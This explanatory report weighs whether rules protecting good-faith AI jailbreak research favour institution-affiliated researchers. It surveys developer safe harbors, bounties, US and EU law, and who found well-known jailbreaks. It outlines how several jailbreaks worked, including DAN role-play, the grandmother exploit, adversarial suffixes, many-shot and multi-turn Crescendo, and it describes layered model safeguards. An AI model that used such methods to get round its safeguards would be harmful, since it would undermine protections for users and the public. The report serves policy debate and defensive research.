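# Do affiliation requirements for AI safety research protection exclude the most productive jailbreak finders?

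## What risks do jailbreak finders face, and what would protect them?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its safeguards should block. Academics, security companies, government testers and pseudonymous hobbyists all look for jailbreaks. AI developers want to know about them so they can fix them, but they forbid most of their customers to search for them. Anyone who does so anyway can lose an account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. Researchers have therefore asked for rules that protect people who search in good faith. Some of the rules and proposals protect only people attached to a university, a company or another recognised institution. The objection to this affiliation requirement is that it excludes the people who find the most jailbreaks.

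### What a jailbreak gets past

Some jailbreaks work on far more requests than others. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text gets forbidden answers to many different requests. A narrow jailbreak works for only one prompt or a few. "Do Anything Now", a passage that circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch, was universal because users could attach it to almost any question, whether about cyberattacks, weapons or sex, and get a reply.

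In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new AI model. Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department nevertheless barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access. The model has since returned.

Anthropic lists four layers that a jailbreak has to get through in Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they also stop some harmless requests.

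Monitoring works more slowly and targets the account. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, automated systems scan the requests that customers' programs send to Gemini models, staff may review suspicious projects by hand, and the company keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. Someone whose prompt gets past the model and its classifiers can therefore still lose their account some weeks later.

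Finders and developers sometimes disagree about which safeguards must be bypassed for a result to count as a jailbreak. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of sensitive answers from Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that they did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards. By that standard, persuading a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse may not count as a finding.

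No developer claims that its safeguards stop every jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that probably no company can currently achieve perfect resistance, that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually.

### Why looking for one breaks the rules

Anyone who opens an account with a large AI developer agrees to a contract that forbids jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its services agreement contains the same ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans getting around safety filters, though Google may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds.

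These clauses apply regardless of who the user is, so a professor who jailbreaks a model from an ordinary account breaks the same term as someone with no affiliation. The professor may be more likely to get an authorisation or an exception, but neither Anthropic nor Google explains in its policy how a jailbreak finder would get one.

Suspension is the most likely consequence. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, and it treats opening another account to get around a ban as a separate violation. OpenAI may suspend anyone who breaches its terms or whose use could cause harm, and users can appeal through its support team. In its help page on enforcing the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's Google account, which for many people also holds their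 email. Researchers have already been suspended, and they often lose more than a subscription because the same account supports the rest of their research.

A company could also sue. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists contract law, copyright law and two federal statutes among the areas of US law that create risk. Breach of contract is the most obvious claim, since jailbreaking violates the company's terms of service. OpenAI sends most disputes with individual customers to private arbitration but can still ask a court to stop abuse of its services.

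The first of the two statutes is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. It allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. It is unclear whether a jailbreak prompt does either, because the user has logged in with a valid account and typed into a text box the company provides. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns only that developers could use the act in this way, and acknowledges that the legal analysis is complicated.

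The other statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), whose section 1201 makes it illegal to get around technical measures that protect copyrighted works, even for research. The US Copyright Office considers petitions for exemptions every three years, and security researchers won one in 2015, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. HackerOne, which runs programmes through which outsiders report flaws, later asked for a broader exemption that would cover AI safety research. One supporter of the campaign for an AI exemption complained of suspended accounts and of fear about the terms of service, according to 404 Media's *It May Soon Be Legal to Jailbreak AI to Expose How It Works*.

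The Copyright Office did not create the exemption the petitioners wanted, but it took the position that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201, as Alger (2024) reported in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists remaining risks, including breaking encryption for AI research that has a purpose other than security, and any liability under the CFAA. For someone who only types prompts, the section 1201 threat now looks small.

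Longpre and colleagues insist that the legal risk is real, though their examples come from related disputes. Security researchers have faced legal action under the CFAA, and when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

Prosecution is the least likely of the three dangers. Many CFAA violations can be crimes, as can violations of section 1201 that are wilful and for commercial advantage or private gain. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but its definition covers testing and correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability", and getting a chatbot to produce hate speech does not clearly fit. Some countries also make it illegal to generate certain material, especially certain images, for any purpose, and a company cannot exempt a researcher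 from criminal law.

### The two safe harbors

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors from MIT, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. They had reviewed the policies of seven developers, and none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). More than 350 people signed an open letter accompanying the proposal.

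The first promise is a legal safe harbor, in which the company agrees not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules for reporting flaws. It makes no DMCA claim, treats the research as "authorized" under the CFAA, and waives the terms of service that would forbid the work. If a third party sues the researcher, the company will say that the research was done in good faith.

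A researcher with that promise could still lose their account, so the authors also want a technical safe harbor. Under it, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts that researchers use in good faith, and it could not restrict research merely because the results would embarrass it. It would also have to run an access programme with independent and timely review of proposals, offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal, and reinstate those it suspended wrongly. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the authors argue that without such a promise, honest researchers avoid the flaws that malicious users keep exploiting.

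The researcher's duties are the same under both promises:

- test only the systems that the company has placed in scope;
- report a flaw promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or harming other users;
- leave other people's data alone, and on stumbling into some, stop, report it and delete every copy.

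For Longpre and colleagues, the most important point in the legal promise is who decides whether a researcher met these duties. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved sole discretion to judge good faith. A promise that a company can withdraw whenever it dislikes a finding gives researchers little protection, so Longpre and colleagues want a standard that researchers could rely on in court.

The legal safe harbor can be applied after the research, when a dispute arises and there is a record of what the person did and whom they told. Protecting accounts is harder, because an automated system detects the forbidden prompt long before anyone reads a report, and at that point a careful tester and a would-be poisoner may look identical. The safe harbor proposal includes two options, either review in advance, delegated to universities and other trusted bodies, or appeal afterwards. The pressure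 to ask who people are and where they work comes mostly from the need to decide early.

### Affiliation, vetting and conduct

A company can attach three different conditions to its protection. Under an affiliation requirement, only people attached to a recognised institution qualify. This is easy to check (an e-mail address may be enough), and the institution can answer for misuse. Under individual vetting, someone checks the person's identity, skill or past findings, which takes more work but allows a person without an employer to qualify. A conduct-based condition has no admission step and protects anyone for as long as they follow the rules. The legal safe harbor is conduct-based. Longpre and colleagues take the idea from an earlier proposal for research on social media, which aimed to set the conditions of access and leave open who gets it.

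Actual rules do not always separate affiliation from other criteria. Anthropic lets some users work with models without classifier restrictions on their output. It manually vets these users for "organizational legitimacy", compliance with its policies and information security practices, so the same procedure covers both affiliation and vetting. In 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", where "academic" could describe the researcher's job or only the type of work.

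Protection depends on affiliation if a researcher would lose it by leaving her job, even if she continued the same work independently and still reported her findings privately.

### The argument, taken apart

The case against affiliation requirements sounds like one thought, but it contains four claims.

1. The available protections require an affiliation.
2. The most productive jailbreak finders do not have one.
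3. Without protection, these people find fewer jailbreaks, or report fewer of those they find.
4. The loss of those findings outweighs whatever misuse the requirement screens out.

Each claim could be false even if the others are true. If most protections depend on conduct rather than affiliation, the first claim is false, and unaffiliated finders already have what they need. If hobbyists keep searching and reporting without protection, the third is false. The requirement may then be unfair to them, but developers lose little. The fourth depends on how someone weighs the risks and benefits, so a person could accept the first three and still want the requirement for a model that might help somebody build a weapon.

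In the second claim, "productive" is ambiguous. It could mean the number of findings, their severity, their novelty, or whether the developer hears about them. Suppose that over a year Mara finds 30 narrow jailbreaks, all variations on known techniques, and reports every one privately. Theo finds a single universal jailbreak of a new kind and posts it on social media without telling the developer.

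| Measure | Mara | Theo | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 30 | 1 | Mara |
| Severity | Each unblocks a request or two | Unblocks a whole class of requests | Theo |
| Novelty | Variations on known techniques | A new technique | Theo |
| Developer told | Privately, every time | At the same moment as everyone else | Mara |

There is no way to convert one row into another, and the rows themselves are less exact than they look. A developer might treat Mara's 30 variations as three findings, or as one. Breadth alone doesn't determine severity, since a narrow jailbreak that gives an expert attacker something new may be worse than a universal one that unlocks what any search engine would turn up. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale also adds points when a technique is public, so Theo made his own finding more severe by posting it, and ranking finders by severity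 alone would oddly give him credit for doing so.

The last row has a different problem, because the rules in dispute partly determine whether a developer hears of a jailbreak. Someone who expects to be suspended for admitting to a jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet or publish under a false name. If unaffiliated finders seldom report, that may be because they are unprotected. A developer who cited their silence as grounds for excluding them would then be mistaking an effect of the exclusion for a reason for it.

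## Which protections require an affiliation?

Few protections require an affiliation, so the first of the four claims, that the available protections require one, is mostly false. Companies and lawmakers require affiliation for programmes that provide free credits, subscriptions or platform data, but almost never for a promise not to act against jailbreak finders. Unaffiliated finders lack protection because there is little for anyone, though a university post or a friend at the company may help with a handful of applications.

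### Promises not to sue

OpenAI added the ambiguous word "academic" to its safe harbor after Longpre and colleagues showed the company a draft of their proposal. In the November 2025 version, the word does not restrict who gets protection. In its bounty rules on Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting flaws, OpenAI promises safe harbor for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy" and lists jailbreaks among the model issues. The next sentence says that OpenAI may pay for "academic research related to model safety" in "very limited cases". A professor might therefore earn a reward that a hobbyist would not, but both have the same safe harbor. OpenAI's general disclosure page addresses "hackers acting in good faith", does not mention academics, and refers readers to the bounty page for details.

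OpenAI's conditions concern conduct. Researchers must report promptly, use only their own accounts, make no threats, and keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days. These rules override any conflicting terms in OpenAI's other agreements, including the ban on jailbreaking in its terms of use.

The page still suits jailbreak research poorly because OpenAI wrote most of it for ordinary security bugs. OpenAI tells researchers to report vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd, but forbids them to report jailbreaks there and directs them to a feedback form instead. The rules of engagement also don't mention account suspensions. Based on the page, a jailbreak finder can be fairly confident of not being sued, but much less confident of keeping their account.

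Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is open to almost anyone but does not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and report flaws. The policy bars no one by identity except people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. But it covers technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's websites and apps, and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

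In May 2026, Anthropic set the same terms for its security bounty, which is open to people without an employer and excludes jailbreaks. In both documents, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a jailbreak to report it by email, with enough detail for staff to reproduce it. Anthropic therefore invites these reports without promising not to sue over the work behind them, whether or not the researcher has an affiliation.

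Cohere, a smaller developer, had a more permissive rule in 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, it allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if the tester disclosed flaws responsibly, though it made no explicit legal promise. (An API lets customers' own programs use a model.) Companies can adopt the ready-made legal promise in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which also depends on the tester's conduct.

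### Free credits for people with an employer

OpenAI requires an affiliation for its research grants. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need "an active affiliation to an academic institution or other research organization", although nonprofits that conduct research can also apply. OpenAI checks that both the applicant and the institution are legitimate. It ties the grant to the institution, so a researcher who moves to another university must apply again and cannot transfer the old credits.

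OpenAI gives successful grant applicants up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for a year, but no protection. It lists red teaming among the subjects it would like to support, yet it holds grant recipients to the same usage policies as other customers. If it suspends a recipient during a safety project, that person has to appeal like anyone else.

OpenAI also says it especially wants to help researchers with "limited financial and institutional resources". Researchers with no institution seem to fit that description best, but they cannot apply. A small research collective might count as an "other research organization", because OpenAI does not define that term in the FAQ.

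Anthropic's equivalent has no stated employer condition. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) invites applications from researchers working on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority, and asks for details of their team and subject. The usual award is again $1,000. Anthropic asked for the "name of research or academic institution" in an earlier version, *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*. It marked the lines for LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles "if you have one", but not the line for the institution.

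It is hard to tell from outside whether belonging to an institution still helps an applicant. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and it doesn't reply individually to people it turns down or give reasons. Successful applicants get credits but no exemption from the *Usage Policy*. Anthropic enforces the policy as usual if an organisation's prompts violate it often enough to reach the company's thresholds, so an alignment researcher who spends the credits on jailbreaking could lose the account that holds them.

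Both companies reserve other giveaways for institutions, and these have even less to do with jailbreaks. Anthropic gives credits for scientific research to people in academia and nonprofit organisations, again without exempting them from its policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers free workspaces to research faculty and postdocs. A new round starting on 23 November 2026 gives each approved researcher three seats. When OpenAI announced free access for academics in July, Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) noted that the offer was for mathematics and the sciences, not for people who study AI.

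OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) don't require an institutional affiliation. They let "safety researchers" apply to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini, for safety research only. But OpenAI could withdraw access without notice, so testers had little security there either. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found a bug bounty at Google but no researcher access programme for Gemini.

### Permission to jailbreak

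A finder who wants permission to jailbreak Anthropic's models has two routes, which Anthropic describes on the help page for its researcher programme.

One protection is open to "close collaborators of Anthropic employees". A researcher who already works with someone at the company can ask that person to start an internal approval process. If the request is approved, Anthropic labels the researcher's account accordingly, which comes close to a technical safe harbor. In effect, this protection requires an affiliation with Anthropic rather than a university, so a hobbyist with a collaborator at the company could qualify where a tenured professor without one would not.

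In 2024, Longpre et al. reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees improved a person's chances with the company's programmes, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. They gathered this informally from their own impressions and those of their colleagues, and admitted that the sample left out people who had been too worried to do the research at all. Nobody has published figures on who applies to these programmes and who gets in, so favouritism remains plausible but unmeasured.

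The other route is a bug bounty. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) takes applications at any time and lists no employer requirement. Accepted applicants receive an invitation on HackerOne and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then have permission to attack a free copy of the latest model and its classifiers, provided they use it only for authorised red teaming.

Anthropic seems to have chosen these people mainly for their skill. In 2024 it sought experienced AI security researchers or people who had shown expertise in finding jailbreaks (HackerOne, *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). The following year it kept the programme invite-only so that it could respond to submissions with timely feedback, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Anthropic therefore vetted people individually and limited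 their number. Published papers would presumably help an applicant, but so would a record of public jailbreaks.

The subject matter excludes more people than the application does. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Mara, the imaginary finder of 30 narrow jailbreaks, would earn nothing. Theo might have earned the full amount for his universal jailbreak, but not if he insisted on posting it, because participants may not disclose any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. That condition could easily deter academics more than hobbyists, because academics' careers depend on publishing.

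Anthropic opened a further channel after the trouble over Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported around 1 July that the company would launch a HackerOne programme for that model, and in a later post Anthropic announced that "security researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks they discover in Fable 5". People can call themselves security researchers without a licence or an employer, so the wording leaves room for hobbyists. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to review their reports but did not mention their accounts or its right to sue.

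The same post shows where identity does matter to Anthropic. It blocks penetration testing, exploit development and bug bounty work in Fable 5 until it has "better controls to limit access to known good actors". These uses target other people's systems, and Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It had already applied this thinking in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how that project gave a small group of organisations that secure critical software access to the company's most capable models. Individuals could not join, but the project offered defenders a powerful tool, which is separate from offering permission to jailbreak it.

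OpenAI also makes jailbreak finders apply for its rewards. In March 2026 it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) for problems such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It invites "interested researchers" to apply when a campaign comes up. OpenAI had explained in its older bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Someone who finds a jailbreak between campaigns can report it through the feedback form but won't be paid.

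Now suppose Mara is a postdoc who resigns to continue the same work at home. She can no longer apply for OpenAI's research credits or free academic seats. She can still apply for OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties, though her application may be less credible. Her legal protection at OpenAI stays the same, and outside Anthropic's bounty she has as little legal protection there as she did before she resigned.

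### What the law adds

American copyright law treats jailbreakers alike because it mostly leaves them alone. When the Copyright Office refused the AI research exemption in 2024, it cleared three techniques in particular, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law:

- using jailbreak prompts to get past a system's guardrails;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

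An act that falls outside the statute needs no exemption, whoever performs it. The refusal may even have left hobbyists better off than an exemption would have, because the Office sometimes limits exemptions to institutions. Its exemption for text and data mining lets researchers break the copy protection on films and e-books to analyse large collections, but only if they are affiliated with a nonprofit college or university, or are students or technical staff working under such a researcher. If the Office had granted an AI exemption with similar limits, hobbyists would have been excluded and would have had to argue that they didn't need it.

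The refusal still leaves researchers without a safe harbor, as the Center points out, and the companies' contracts apply as before. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires an affiliation for access to some platform data, but it does not cover jailbreaking a model. Vetted researchers can obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, and they must belong to a research organisation. Access to data that is already public on those services is wider. Researchers at nonprofit bodies and associations can also get it if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure.

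The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance with the AI Act, comes closer to a safe harbor. Signatories agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate legally over the testing or over what the evaluators publish, provided that the evaluators do not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety, threaten anyone with their findings or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. These conditions concern conduct, but each company also publishes its own criteria for accepting evaluators, so a hobbyist would have to be accepted before the promise protected them.

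US state legislators have given researchers no such protection. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills in seven states, four of which are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. (Disclose.io promotes standard terms for reporting flaws, and OpenAI based its own policy on them.) The bills require large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. They create no offence for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model, so there is no protection to which an affiliation requirement could apply.

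Disclose.io does expect an indirect effect, which it labels as its own inference. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. Michigan's bill, for instance, covers attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and makes no exception for authorised tests. An ordinary test would never cause the harm the bill addresses, which starts at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But a developer has to decide what to block before knowing the outcome, so it will consider the worst a capability could do.

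Disclose.io prefers the Connecticut law, which defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. Under that definition, a tester who has the owner's permission is not an attacker, whoever employs her. This would help people who use a model to test something else. It would help jailbreak finders much less, because they test the model itself and would need permission from the same company that forbids jailbreaking.

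### Proposals that give institutions a role

Longpre and colleagues wrote the conduct-based safe harbor, but they also wrote the most developed plan to put institutions in charge of access. They wanted universities, government bodies and civil society organisations to choose the researchers, because companies might favour friendly ones.

Each partner organisation would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's requests to the developer, and would decide which researchers in its network could use them. If a researcher misused the model, the developer could trace the requests to the partner's keys, and the partner would be responsible. Longpre and colleagues cite a precedent in social media research, where the University of Michigan is the intermediary for access to Meta's user data. They suggest a pilot through the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares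 computing and other resources with researchers. The first partners would include academic organisations in several countries and nonprofits such as AI2, EleutherAI and MLCommons.

The terms would not exclude a hobbyist, because a partner could approve people it does not employ. EleutherAI, which grew out of an online community, might vouch for a talented pseudonymous tester. A university that has to answer for misuse would probably be more cautious and prefer people it can discipline. Any partner also needs to know whom it is approving, which might deter a finder who values anonymity.

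The paper raises the concern that companies could pick only a few partners or leave out the more critical organisations. As a fallback for developers that refuse to delegate, it proposes an appeal after suspension. This doesn't require an affiliation, but the researcher has already lost the account by then.

A second proposal is less focused on academics than it looks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) for the Federation of American Scientists, urged Congress to "empower the thousands of cutting-edge researchers at U.S. universities". On its own, that phrase might suggest that they wanted a safe harbor for academics.

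Klyman and colleagues' actual requests are broader. They want the Defense Department to extend its planned AI bug bounty from security flaws to "unsafe model behaviors", and the draft clause puts no condition on who may take part. They also want generative AI added to the safe harbor for social media research in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. They describe that protection in terms of strict rules for good-faith research. They say that much of the existing work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers may not dare to break the terms of service. They mention universities to persuade Congress that the talent exists, but do not make university affiliation a condition.

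### How the rules divide

Formal affiliation requirements are rare and mostly control money, data or access to special models. None of the rules above requires jailbreak finders to have an employer in order to be protected. Selection is the more serious obstacle, because companies give the clearest permission to jailbreak to people they have picked. Most of the programmes in the middle of this table could admit people without an affiliation, but the companies do not publish enough about their decisions to show how often they do, so it is uncertain how far selection favours institutions.

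| Rule or proposal | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal affiliation requirement** | | |
| OpenAI's research credits | People at a research organisation; research nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits, no protection |
| OpenAI's free academic seats | Research faculty and postdocs, with academic collaborators | Free ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's science credits | Researchers in academia and nonprofits | Credits, no protection |
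| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | A small group of organisations | Access to Mythos models |
| US text-and-data-mining exemption | Researchers at nonprofit colleges and universities | Permission to break copy protection for analysis |
| EU Digital Services Act, internal data | Vetted members of research organisations | Platform data |
| **Selection that may favour the affiliated** | | |
| Anthropic's exemption for collaborators | People who work closely with an employee and pass internal approval | Permission to jailbreak |
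| Anthropic's safety research credits | Applicants it chooses | Credits, no protection |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Applicants it accepts | Permission to jailbreak a test copy; up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI's private campaigns | Applicants it accepts | Rewards for jailbreaks on chosen topics |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators a company accepts | A promise of no legal retaliation |
| Longpre and colleagues' delegation plan | People a partner organisation approves | Access through the partner's keys |
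| **Open regardless of affiliation** | | |
| OpenAI's safe harbor | Anyone who follows the rules | Safe harbor that covers jailbreak research |
| Anthropic's legal safe harbor | Anyone not excluded by sanctions | Legal protection, but not for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | "Security researchers" | Review of their reports |
| Copyright Office's 2024 reading | Anyone | Grounds to resist a section 1201 claim over jailbreak prompts |
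| Klyman and colleagues' safe harbor | Anyone who meets good-faith rules | Legal protection, if Congress acts |

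## Who found the best-known jailbreaks?

Students and hobbyists found many of the jailbreaks that made headlines in ChatGPT's first eighteen months, but researchers at Amazon found the one with the largest consequences. This gives only mixed support to the second claim, that the most productive finders have no affiliation. Unaffiliated people have found jailbreaks that developers then had to fix. It is harder to tell whether they find more than everyone else, because a jailbreak only becomes famous if somebody publicises it.

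### Posts on Reddit, Mastodon and X

Sources credit two different Reddit users with "Do Anything Now", or DAN. Business Insider names walkerspider, a college student in electrical engineering who spent about an hour on his prompt and posted it in December 2022. He had seen people on a ChatGPT forum making "evil" versions of the chatbot and wanted a neutral one. In an interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he described his message to ChatGPT as "Be your real self". Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the first guide to Seabout, who posted it on 15 December. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, so hobbyists took about two weeks to produce the jailbreak, and they posted it on a public forum where OpenAI could read it.

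DAN worked by giving the model a character to play, and users soon tried other characters. In the most famous of these attempts, someone asked Clyde, a Discord chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to act as a late grandmother, and got instructions for making napalm. OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023) dates the incident to 19 April 2023. According to Kotaku, an administrator named Annie shared the exchange on Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers, though she may not have been the first to try it.

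Alex Albert collected jailbreak prompts on a public website, JailbreakChat, and wrote many himself. Fortune (2023) described him as a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington who saw the chatbot's refusals as puzzles. In March 2023, he demonstrated flaws in GPT-4 a day after its launch. When VentureBeat interviewed him about them, his newsletter had gained about 2,500 subscribers in less than a month. He later became Anthropic's first prompt engineer, according to AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*.

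OpenAI launched GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny the Liberator, who works under a pseudonym, posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 p.m. Anyone could use it by pasting the text into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched the flaw, VentureBeat reported. Pliny then used OpenAI's own tool for customising ChatGPT to publish an already jailbroken version, which OpenAI took down within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*. Pliny claims to be a white hat hacker, someone who attacks systems to improve them, but published both jailbreaks before OpenAI had fixed them.

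### Papers from universities and companies

The best-known academic jailbreak came from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Andy Zou and his co-authors used a program to generate adversarial suffixes, strings of text that they added to forbidden requests. Metz (2023) reported that the method let anyone get nearly unlimited harmful information out of the leading chatbots. Fast Company reported that the team had told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beforehand. The companies had time to block the particular strings in the paper but could not block such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, a co-author, said the team had thousands of these strings.

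So a single university team with a program could produce more jailbreaks than all the hobbyists on Reddit, though a developer might count them as one finding, like Mara's 30 variations. Computer scientists at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also automated the work by building Masterkey, a language model that writes jailbreak prompts for other chatbots (AI Business, *AI Jailbreaks*, 2024).

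Two companies published jailbreaks found by their own staff in April 2024. Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking exploits the very long prompts that newer models accept, and Microsoft's Crescendo works towards a forbidden answer over several turns of conversation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported at the end of 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

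Academics also study why jailbreaks work, which hobbyists have less reason to do. In June 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell traced one type of jailbreak to models' difficulty telling their own text from a user's, according to Willison (2026). When they rewrote their attack text in a different style but kept its meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Someone who only wants an answer from the model would consider that a failed jailbreak, but it is more useful to a developer than another working prompt because it points to the cause.

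Some finders report jailbreaks through an intermediary. On 30 January 2025, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, which describes the jailbreak that became known as Time Bandit.

| Jailbreak | Finder and position at the time | Date | How it became public |
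|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | walkerspider, a student, or Seabout, another Reddit user | December 2022 | Reddit post |
| JailbreakChat prompts | Alex Albert, a student, and other contributors | From February 2023 | Public website |
| Grandmother role-play | Uncertain; Annie, a Mastodon administrator, shared it | April 2023 | Mastodon post |
| Adversarial suffixes | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety | July 2023 | Paper, after notice to three developers |
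| Masterkey | Computer scientists at Nanyang Technological University | Reported January 2024 | Published research |
| Many-shot | Anthropic staff | April 2024 | Published research |
| Crescendo | Microsoft staff | April 2024 | Published research |
| GPT-4o jailbreak | Pliny, pseudonymous | 13 May 2024 | Post on X |
| Time Bandit | Someone who reported it to CERT/CC | January 2025 | CERT/CC notice |

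### Who was in the early communities?

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the first systematic study of the jailbreaks that ordinary users share. Most of the team worked at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They classified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly based on users' tags. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

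The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

At nine each, the small, persistent core of 28 accounts posted about 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of the total, whereas the accounts that posted once must have contributed something like 45%. A developer who protected only the most dedicated hobbyists would have left out the sources of most of the jailbreaks in the collection. The dedicated hobbyists may have written better jailbreaks, but a count of posts doesn't measure quality.

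Shen and colleagues conclude from the one-off accounts that amateurs, rather than professionals, do most of the sharing. They may well be right, but the evidence is indirect, because a professional can post once under a false name, one person can run several accounts, and people share prompts they didn't write. The researchers chose not to identify anyone, so they could not count how many posters worked in AI or at a university. They also missed at least one origin, since their first sighting of DAN dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after Seabout's guide.

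The team tested 55 of the jailbreaks on six models, using 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policy forbade. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt succeeded almost every time. But across the six models, the jailbreaks succeeded most often on political lobbying and legal opinions, which are not among the most dangerous things a chatbot can produce. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time, although small changes in wording restored much of their effectiveness.

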